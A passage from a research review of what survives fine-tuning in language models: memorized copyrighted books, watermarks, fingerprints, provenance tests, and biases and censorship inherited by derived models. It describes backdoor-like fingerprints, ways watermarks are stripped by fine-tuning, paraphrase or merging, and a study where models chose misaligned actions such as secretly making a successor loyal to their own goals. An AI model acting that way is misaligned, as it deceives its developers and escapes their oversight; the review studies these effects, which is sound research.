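Two controls indicate that the fine-tuning restored access to text the model already held. Giving the pretrained version the same training did not improve its recall, so the new passages were not teaching it the books. Recall of the other four books also stayed close to the minimum. Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the texts, added two of them only after Llama's training data cutoff. If fine-tuning had only made the model better at guessing old-fashioned prose, recall of those two should have improved as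 well.

This second control is slightly weaker than it looks, because neither late addition had any ratings on the book site Goodreads, and obscure books are hard to extract anyway. A larger test with 32 books helps, since it included a late addition with thousands of ratings, and that book was not extracted either. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, and 30 tokens is below the usual minimum, but chance is very unlikely to produce a median of 0.9 across a whole book.

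In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported a much stronger version of this effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, a task that a company selling writing software might well choose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Book memorization coverage is the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in matches of at least five consecutive words, combining 100 attempts at each passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% and never produced a match longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for some books, and the longest match exceeded 460 words.

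A model fine-tuned on one author's books can reproduce text by other authors. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, and the models reproduced text by 32 other authors. Five randomly chosen pairings of authors gave similar results. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, also gave similar results when the researchers tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

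Training on synthetic stories had a much weaker effect on the same book. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. Learning to expand summaries is therefore not enough to make GPT-4o recite long passages. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reconnects a model to stored text when the new data resembles or repeats its pretraining data.

The comparison does not fully establish that explanation, because Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in style and vocabulary and were probably also part of pretraining. If fine-tuning on new literary fiction that no model had seen led the models to reproduce the books just as well, literary style would be enough to explain the result.

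The models must have learned the long matches before fine-tuning, though the mechanism is much less clear. The books were not in the fine-tuning data, and a summary cannot supply hundreds of words in exactly the right order. Llama 3.1 405B provides direct evidence because Meta released versions from before and after instruction tuning. Coverage reached 92% in the pretrained version, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

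It is harder to say whether the models learned from complete books or from excerpts online. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words had no exact copy in two very large collections of web text, but when Liu and colleagues ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were missing. They also found 80 of the 81 books in pirated collections known to AI developers. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models learned from complete books, because one of those collections holds more than 190,000 books and would include most popular titles.

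### The dispute over measurement

Cooper published a critique of the study in September 2026, after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing it. Cooper has co-written much of the research on extraction, including work that uses the 50-token standard.

Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can expose text a model memorized earlier, as a previous experiment with ChatGPT and *New York Times* articles had shown. Cooper also finds it very plausible that the technique could reveal large amounts of copyrighted text in leading models, and treats the matches of hundreds of words as genuine. Cooper's criticism mainly concerns the coverage figures and what they imply for copyright.

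The main objection is that five words are too few, because many five-word phrases are common enough for a model to write by chance, especially with 100 attempts at each passage. Liu and colleagues' own results support this. Gemini's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* was 40.5%, but its longest match was only 19 words. Cooper counts 24 such cases among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage between 20% and 51% and no match longer than 20 words.

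Cooper also complains that the study does not report how long the matches were. One version of the paper does, and the lengths largely confirm the objection. In the tests on other authors' books, average coverage was 48.5%, but about three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of 50 words or more, so these long matches covered roughly 3% of an average book.

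However, the stronger claim holds for a few books. Matches longer than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in GPT-4o, and 42% of *Sapiens* in Gemini. These matches are well above the standard Cooper defends.

Cooper's second objection is that the summaries may give away the answer. Each is about half as long as the passage it describes and follows the same order, so it supplies names, events and some of the wording. Liu and colleagues discard a match if it repeats five consecutive words of the summary, but a model could still build a short match from scattered pieces. This is a serious problem for short matches, but it cannot explain the long ones, as Cooper acknowledges. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book from the one summarized.

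The most useful missing experiment would repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, where any coverage would have to be a false positive. Liu and colleagues instead compared books with what the models wrote for other, unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11%. That estimates how much coverage is coincidental, but not how much comes from text leaked through the summaries, because in this comparison the models were not given summaries of the books being scored.

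The synthetic-story test does include leakage, and GPT-4o's coverage of 19.4% on it suggests that the true floor could be well above 11%. But 19.4% is an imperfect floor, because the synthetic training may also have released some memorized text. DeepSeek produced a 90-word match after the same training. The average of 48.5% is still far above both figures, but nobody knows how much of the difference is memory and how much is better imitation of literary prose.

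Cooper's remaining objections concern copyright. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could easily extract substantial parts of books instead of buying them. Cooper points out that the method requires a copy of the book, first to write the summaries and then to pick out the matching fragments. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500.

This is convincing as an argument against substitution. Liu and colleagues raise a different risk, that a novelist using a fine-tuned writing assistant could receive somebody else's paragraph without recognising it. The cost matters less here because this would take one prompt and no copy of the book. A later section covers the separate legal question of whether the weights themselves count as a copy.

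### Which texts fade

In the Llama models, instruction tuning mainly blocked access to the books and left much of their text in the weights. Very small changes were enough to restore access. Ma and colleagues found that their fine-tuning changed only about 14% of the weights by more than 1%, and 0.15% by more than 100%, mostly in the earliest layers. A developer who finds no memorized books in an instruction-tuned model therefore cannot assume that models derived from it will not reproduce any.

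StarCoder2's losses could be of either kind, because nobody tried to recover the missing passages by training the models on other code from the original data, as Ma and colleagues did with books. Salerno and colleagues did sort the passages by type, and some types were lost much faster than others.

| Type of text | 3B: passages reproduced before and after | 3B: share kept | 15B: passages reproduced before and after | 15B: share kept |
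|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 115 → 53 | 46% | 136 → 62 | 46% |
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 124 → 31 | 25% | 133 → 47 | 35% |
| Documentation | 32 → 4 | 13% | 52 → 16 | 31% |
| Licence notices | 85 → 8 | 9% | 94 → 15 | 16% |

Licence notices faded most. The 3B model reproduced 68.55% of those tested before fine-tuning and 6.45% afterwards. Relative to the share reproduced before fine-tuning, ordinary code lasted better than stored data, perhaps because a model trained on more Java can produce some of it without having memorized it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that stored data lasted best, because the fine-tuned models still reproduced a larger share of it than of any other common type, but the models had also reproduced far more of it before fine-tuning.

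The loss of licence notices is surprising because models usually retain text that is repeated often in their training data. Nearly half of the memorized guideline passages that Li and colleagues examined by hand were the same website disclaimer, and Meditron's total of memorized passages barely fell, so Meditron must have retained much of this boilerplate.

Competition from similar text may explain the difference. StarCoder2's original data excluded code under strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. All the fine-tuning files came from projects with such licences. After fine-tuning, the 3B model could reproduce 185 of 284 licence passages from the new files. Licence notices tend to open in similar ways, so the new ones may have replaced the old ones. Meditron's exam questions contained nothing likely to displace a disclaimer.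 No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Memorized text from popular books is the most likely to be recovered, probably because well-known books appear more often online. The number of Goodreads ratings correlated with recovery at 0.5 in Ma and colleagues' larger test and at 0.7 in Liu and colleagues' study.

Much less is known about text that appears only once or twice in the training data, which is how private information often enters a dataset. The passages used to test StarCoder2 were all repeated in its training data, and famous books are repeated too. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 hospital records without removing identifying details, and its outputs reproduced 3,192 names, dates, ages and locations from the records. They did not test whether those details would survive if another hospital fine-tuned the model.

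## Do watermarks, fingerprints and other traces of origin survive?

The developer of an open-weight model may want to know whether the model generated a particular text, or whether a competitor's supposedly new model is a fine-tuned copy. The developer can plant a mark of origin before release or look for traces that ordinary training leaves behind.

Planted watermarks have mostly faded within a few hundred to a few thousand steps of full fine-tuning. Some traces that nobody planted have lasted much longer. One test of the weights still linked a model to its ancestor after another 750 billion tokens of training.

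### How a text watermark works

A text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can check. In a widely used scheme, the key and the preceding token split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The model adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before it chooses the next token. The split changes with the preceding token, so readers don't see the model favouring any particular word.

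The bonus matters most when many words would fit, and hardly changes anything when only one makes sense. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model gives every token the same probability. A bonus of 2 then raises the chance of a green token from 25% to 0.25e² ÷ (0.25e² + 0.75), or 71%.

To test a text, the key holder recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text of 200 tokens without a watermark, about 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If 80 are green, the count is 4.9 standard deviations above the expected number. A count at least that high would occur by chance in about two in a million texts without a watermark.

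If fine-tuning weakens the bias and only 58 of the 200 tokens are green, the count is weak evidence of a watermark, because about 11% of ordinary texts would score at least that high. With the same share of green tokens, a text of 2,000 tokens would contain 580, which is 4.1 standard deviations above the expected 500. A weakened watermark may therefore be detectable in a long report but not in an email.

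Researchers usually set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% or 5% of unwatermarked texts, then report the share of watermarked texts it catches. That share would still be about 1% or 5% if the watermark had disappeared completely. A 5% false positive rate is too high for many uses, since a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students.

### Putting the watermark into the weights

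A company that offers a model through its own website can apply the green bonus every time the model chooses a word. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model with their own software and can leave the bonus out, so the weights themselves have to produce the bias toward green words.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, compared several ways to do this. One is distillation, which trains the model to copy the word probabilities of a version that applies the green bonus. Another, GaussMark, adds random noise ε to one group of weights. To test a text, the owner calculates g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely, and checks whether it lines up with the noise:

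**z = (ε · g) ÷ (σ‖g‖)**

Here σ is the strength of the noise. For text that has nothing to do with the model, ε and g should be unrelated and z should be close to zero. A third method adds noise to an extra component in the last layer. Popular open-weight models don't have that component, so a user could easily find and delete it.

The researchers watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it in ways that users commonly do, and had it write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles. The table shows the share of these continuations that the detector flagged, at a false positive rate of 5%.

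| Change to the model | Distilled green-list watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99% | 99% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99% | 96% |
| Half the weights removed (WANDA) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Maths, LoRA, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Maths, full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Web text, full fine-tuning, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
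| Web text, full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Rounding or removing weights barely affected the watermarks, probably because these techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning on web text did far more damage. After 2,500 steps, the distilled watermark had a persistence of (22 − 5) ÷ (99 − 5), or 0.18. LoRA did less damage but still reduced detection to 52%.

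The test on web text may have been unusually hard on the distilled watermark, because the researchers had used the same collection of text to train the watermark into the model. That can't fully explain why it faded, since GaussMark involves no such training and faded almost as much.

The results for maths look better than they are because the texts in the table are news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the models on answers to maths questions, none of the watermarks was durable. People who fine-tune a model for maths will mostly use it for maths, so most of what it writes may carry no detectable watermark.

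Part of that weakness may come from the type of text rather than from fine-tuning. A maths answer often leaves little choice of words, so it has less room for a watermark. Code has the same problem, and watermarks are harder to detect in it even without fine-tuning.

### Why watermarks fade, and attempts to stop it

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its new training text, and ordinary text has no watermark, so nearly every dataset pushes the model away from the planted bias, whatever its subject. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a watermarked Llama 3 8B. The watermark stayed detectable after fine-tuning on watermarked text, but not after fine-tuning on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on text written to favour red tokens also weakened it substantially.

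The same paper's method, OpenMark, uses this finding in training. It estimates which changes to the weights would erase the watermark fastest, then trains the model so that small changes in that direction weaken it less. It also trains the detector's pattern of green and red tokens together with the model, because a model trained on a fixed pattern may learn only an approximation of it.

OpenMark becomes less effective after fine-tuning, but the loss is slower than with the best earlier methods. It caught 92% of texts from the unmodified model at a false positive rate of 1%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it caught 54.3% at 300 steps, 40.5% at 900 and 16.9% at 1,500. Persistence fell from 0.59 at 300 steps to 0.17 at 1,500. The detection rate fell similarly for maths, from 43% to 17%. The best earlier methods had rates of 22% and 8%.

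Planting the watermark with more text also helps it survive, but makes the model's writing less natural, as measured by perplexity. When Xue and colleagues increased that text from 32 million to 160 million tokens, detection after 1,500 steps of maths training rose from 29% to 72%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The perplexity of the model's output, which measures how hard the text is for another model to predict, rose from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the original model.

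Gloaguen and colleagues found that in GPT-2, a much smaller model, durability stopped improving after a little over a billion tokens of watermark training. They also trained one GPT-2 model on the watermark from the start. After full fine-tuning on maths, the detector still caught 96% of its ordinary web-style texts, compared with 91% for a model that received equally long watermark training after pretraining. The researchers suggest that the first model kept the watermark because it had never learned from unwatermarked text. That is plausible, but few developers would want to pretrain a model this way.

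Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, instead changed only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activations h into a score for each token. They replaced its weight matrix U with U + ΔW, so that ΔWh acts as the green bonus. The matrix ΔW contains 254 green lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which of them have the most influence. The detector compares how likely a text of T tokens is under the watermarked and original models:

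**score = (1/T) Σ log [p_watermarked(token) ÷ p_original(token)]**

The researchers then fine-tuned the watermarked models on Alpaca with LoRA. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector still caught about 100% of news texts from both models. On answers to instructions, it caught 70% from Llama 2 7B and 45% from Mistral 7B. This fits the earlier finding that the signal is weakest on the newly learned task, but the comparison includes no score for such answers before fine-tuning.

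The good results on news call for some caution because, in that test, LoRA did not change the last layer, which contains the watermark. In another test, Bakshi and colleagues trained adapters on the last layer too, using about 60 million tokens of web text. All the watermarks they compared became harder to detect, though OpenStamp remained the strongest.

OpenStamp also works only if the original weights stay secret. Anyone with both the original and watermarked weights could subtract one from the other to recover ΔW, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Its score can't be converted into a probability that the text is unwatermarked, because the typical score of unwatermarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

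### Secret questions and answers

A developer who mainly wants to recognise copies of a model can plant a fingerprint, usually a secret question with a secret answer. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the developer trains the model on a random string. To check a suspect model, the developer enters the start of the string and sees whether the model completes it.

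A fingerprint of this kind is technically a harmless backdoor, with the question as the trigger and the answer as the hidden behaviour, so the backdoor experiments give a rough idea of how well fingerprints might last. After ordinary fine-tuning, plain backdoors worked anywhere from almost never to 70% of the time. A fingerprint may last better than many of those backdoors, because ordinary training data are unlikely to contain anything that competes with a random string.

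The owner also needs only a few answers to survive. If a developer plants 20 pairs and each has an independent 20% chance of surviving, there is a 99% chance that at least one survives. A single correct completion of a long random string would be very strong evidence, since an unrelated model would almost never produce it by chance. Independence is doubtful, though, because the pairs resemble one another and one round of training could weaken them all. The 20% figure also comes from a backdoor experiment, and only a test on fingerprints could show whether it is realistic for them.

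Each question-answer pair may work for only one public accusation. Once the owner reveals a pair to prove that a model is a copy, the model's operator can block the question or train the model to stop giving that answer.

### A trace in the order of the units

Zhu and colleagues developed a test that needs no planted mark and relies on a chance feature of how training begins. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order doesn't affect the model's output as long as each unit keeps its connections.

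Training starts from random weights, which largely determine what each unit ends up doing. There is no reason to expect unit 5 to do the same thing in two models that started from different random weights, even if they were trained on identical data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally doesn't reorder them, so unit 5 of a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 5 of its parent.

The basic test has five steps:

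1. Take the same layer from both models and describe each hidden unit by its incoming weights or by its activity on a set of inputs.
2. Calculate how similar each unit in the first model is to each unit in the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the greatest total similarity.
4. Check whether the pairing preserves the original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [h(h² − 1)]. Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units.
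5. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would show at least this much agreement, and combine the p-values from all layers.

If the models are independent, every pairing of their units is equally likely. Five units can be paired in 120 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance once in 120 cases. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units, so even a moderate correlation is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

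The p-value is valid whatever data the two models were trained on, as long as the training of at least one of them treated all units in a layer alike, as standard methods do. A developer who knows how its own model was trained can therefore test a suspect model without trusting the suspect model's owner.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, and their test correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. The most demanding case was Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. It had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, and the p-value was still too small for the computer to represent. Another comparison linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

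The researchers also checked whether similar training could cause a false alarm. They trained two models on the same data, but with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and compared them at four points with four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

Someone could hide a model's origin from the basic test by shuffling the units, which would not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version for layers in which two sets of weights feed the same units. Any shuffle that preserves the output should have to reorder both sets the same way. The test pairs the units once for each set and checks whether the two pairings agree, so the order of the units doesn't matter.

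This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. All the related pairs scored close to zero. It also worked when the researchers replaced a layer with a new one, twice as wide, trained to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and the new layer still matched Llama 2 every time. An opponent who changed many parts of the model at once could be a harder test.

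The second version can also compare models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

### Evidence from answers alone

A company that copies a model may offer it only through an online service, so outsiders cannot examine its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The test sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The prompts avoid obvious continuations, which almost any model would predict.

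Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. It flags the suspect as derived from the possible parent only if the suspect agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. The gap is about 6.3 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. With 52% and 50%, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the test would not flag the suspect.

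Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion weights. The method found 80–90% of the true parent–child relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were correct.

The test allows at most a 5% risk that a lucky choice of prompts makes the possible parent look closer than a control. It can't limit the risk that two independent models really are alike, for instance because both learned medicine from the same textbooks. Well-chosen controls reduce this second risk, but nobody can calculate how much remains. The share of accusations that are correct would also probably be lower where copying is rare, because the same error rate would produce more false accusations for each real copy.

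Zhu and colleagues' results show how a model's outputs can mislead about its origin. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but by their measure the two models' predictions differed more than those of two independently trained models. Nikolić and colleagues use a different measure and compare the result with controls, which may explain their test's success rate. Some of the relationships their test missed could still involve heavily retrained models like Code Llama.

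### Which model came first?

If two models are similar, the first may descend from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. Neither the weight-independence test nor the output-based test can distinguish these cases, so investigators need other evidence, such as release dates.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses a signal that does depend on direction. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit part of that increase. For each task τ, the method calculates how much better model m fits the examples than model f does:

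**δ_τ(f → m) = average of [log p_m(answer) − log p_f(answer)]**

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths, and someone else then fine-tunes the maths model on law. From the maths model to the law model, only the law score should rise. From the base model to the law model, both scores should rise, which suggests that another model came between them. From the law model back to the maths model, the law score should fall. The method uses these patterns to score every possible pair of parent and child, then finds the family tree with the highest total.

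The researchers tested the method on 25 family trees they had built from three base models and seven tasks. When they used the actual fine-tuning examples, the method clearly detected the direction of descent, identifying the correct parent for 74% of the models. In a tree of seven models, random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, because each model has six possible parents.

The conditions were also much easier than those on a public model site. The tester knew every task used in the tree and, in the main setup, which model was the root. No model was missing, every fine-tune used a single task and the same training settings, and nobody had merged models. When the tester used new examples of the same tasks instead of the original ones, the method still did better on average than a baseline that relied on similar outputs. Its accuracy could be much lower on Hugging Face, where undeclared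 parents and unknown training data are common.

An earlier method, MoTHer, also produces family trees that show which model was derived from which. It connects models whose weights are close together and infers which is the parent from the shape of each model's weight distribution. It therefore needs the weights of every model in the tree, whereas the likelihood method needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers. Many online services don't provide those probabilities either.

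### How the methods compare

| Method | What the tester needs | Protection against false alarms | Direction of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | A text and the secret key; some methods also need the owner's model | A threshold set on unwatermarked text | Points back to the marked model |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret pairs and access to the suspect model's answers | Answers too unusual to guess | Points back to the marked model |
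| Weight-independence test | The weights of both models | Exact p-values in the basic version | No |
| Output-based test | Next tokens from the suspect, the possible parent and the controls | Comparison with control models | No |
| Family trees from likelihoods | Probabilities from every model, and examples of every task | No fixed error rate; it always produces a tree | Yes, with errors |

A planted mark can show which of two models was derived from the other, because the owner knows which model it was first put in. This only helps if the owner can prove that the mark was there before release, for example by depositing the key with a third party.

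Merging affects the methods differently. Merging a model carrying OpenMark's watermark in equal parts with the unwatermarked original cut detection from 99% to 57%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues consider such a merge harsher than most real ones, because people usually merge models from the same family, which would all carry the watermark. The weight-based approach can find shared parts in a model assembled from several sources. Zhu and colleagues found that the embedding layer and some of the attention weights in StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably came from Mistral 7B. The likelihood method assumes a single parent, so it can't represent a merge.

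Distillation nearly reverses the ranking. A student with its own random starting weights counts as independent in the weight test, even if it learned everything from its teacher's answers. A watermark can pass to that student, because training on watermarked text is one way to plant a watermark. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained this way picked up only part of the pattern, and detection was less accurate than for the teacher. A secret question and answer probably wouldn't pass to the student, since they wouldn't appear in the teacher's ordinary output. The output-based test might detect that the student resembles its teacher, but it couldn't show whether the student had copied weights or only answers.

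Deliberate disguise does the most damage to methods that examine a model's behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning already removes much of a watermark, and rewriting the text weakens it further. When another model paraphrased OpenMark's texts once, detection fell from 92% to 32%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The test by Nikolić and colleagues does not cover deliberate evasion. Of these methods, only the second version of the weight test was designed for and tested against a disguised model, but outsiders cannot use it if the weights are private.

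## Do biases, political refusals and other dispositions pass to derived models?

A disposition is a tendency that appears across many situations, such as favouring one government's view of events or giving a different answer when somebody rewords the question. Dispositions are harder to trace than watermarks because new training data can produce the same tendency independently. Some dispositions from pretraining have largely survived ordinary fine-tuning, but training aimed directly at a disposition can change it quickly. When a model learns only from another model's answers, whether it picks up the other's dispositions depends heavily on whether the two started from the same weights.

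### Learning from stories about AI

Many web texts describe AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model trained on them may learn to expect an AI assistant to behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

The researchers measured misalignment with questions that offer an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For each of 2,671 such questions, the researchers generated thousands of news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents about an AI in a similar situation. They trained some models on documents in which the AI behaved well and others on documents in which it behaved badly.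 When used throughout training, these documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers also trained a model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out.

Every model then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures come from tests where the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

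| Material about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples in the last 9% of training only | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples in a short extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% of training only | 67% | 42% |
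| Bad examples in a short extra stage at the end | 74% | 43% |

The gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples throughout was about 36 percentage points before post-training and 24 after, so roughly 70% of it persisted. With other system prompts, between 60% and 80% persisted.

The models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. On 1,503 questions for which the researchers generated no documents, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 7% of the time after post-training, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. But those questions had the same two-option format as the others, and fiction about kindly AI characters in everyday settings helped much less. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as narcissism. The models may therefore have retained only a fairly narrow expectation about how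 an AI acts in high-stakes situations.

A model can also get a low score without special pretraining. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from another developer, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time on the same test. It differs from Tice and colleagues' models in too many ways to tell which part of its training was responsible.

Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. However, the models trained on bad examples only near the end finished worse than the ordinary model, so exposure alone can't explain this. The timing or amount of exposure would also have to matter, since the late models trained on only about a tenth as many bad examples.

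Oddly, the misalignment rate of the model with bad examples throughout fell sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The researchers trained each version only once, so the drop may be partly due to chance. It is too early to conclude that bad examples make a model safer.

To see whether later users might undo the effect, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. The elasticity hypothesis, which the next section discusses, would instead predict a drift back towards the rates they had before post-training.

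The researchers also fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained with good examples throughout. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, that model recommended absolute censorship. Its good disposition had survived training on unrelated material, but did not reliably protect it against training on narrow sets of harmful advice.

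### Biases that appear only after fine-tuning

People often prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. Language models show many such cognitive biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines whether these biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data used later.

They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different instruction datasets. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets, three times per combination, and tested the results for 32 biases. Each test compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one that contains a misleading detail. For example, before asking how much money to allocate, the second prompt might ask whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive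 score means the detail shifted the answer in the expected direction.

The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Sharing a pretrained model made two models about 11% closer, compared with about 4% for sharing instruction data, so pretraining mattered more. The groups still overlapped a good deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in public versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that others had fully fine-tuned.

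OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment compares whole starting models rather than pretraining data alone. This hardly matters to someone choosing a base model, who gets its size, architecture and pretraining data together.

A base model can also influence a bias that it doesn't yet show. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On valid arguments, the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their developers' instruction tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias.

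Earlier work on social bias reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the hypothesis that stereotypes in a pretrained model cause unfair decisions after fine-tuning, known as the bias transfer hypothesis. They reduced bias in pretrained models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks, including predicting people's occupations from short biographies. This did little to make the classifiers fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the unfairness better than bias in the pretrained models did.

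The two findings may be compatible. Biographies labelled with occupations directly teach a classifier which people to associate with which jobs, so they can easily override what it learned before. General instruction data rarely teach a model how to react to an irrelevant number, so the base model's tendencies are more likely to persist. Backdoors also faded quickly when the fine-tuning data opposed them and slowly otherwise.

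### Political censorship in DeepSeek's R1

Many people build on Chinese open-weight models, so it matters whether political restrictions come with the weights. The restrictions can be strong. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues changed only the country in each request. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China, and the gap appeared even among open-weight models.

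Liu and colleagues warn that restrictions stored in the weights will carry over to every fine-tuned copy. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, raise the same concern about DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Neither paper tests whether the restrictions survive fine-tuning.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested derived models in *R1dacted*. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three models from other developers did not treat as harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. In the rest it refused outright. The researchers then tried the same prompts on six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples.

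The prompt set was designed so that R1 censored all 10,030 prompts. The six distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts, so persistence was at most 0.003. Most of the prompts they still censored concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

A later paper, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it, but they measured almost no transfer. Ko tested 17 models, including R1 but none of its distilled versions, so these tests add no evidence on whether the censorship transfers.

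Distillation can pass on censorship if the training data contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary distillation examples and trained a 7B Qwen model on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. With only ten censored examples, all using the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%. DeepSeek's own distillation data therefore probably contained very few censored answers.

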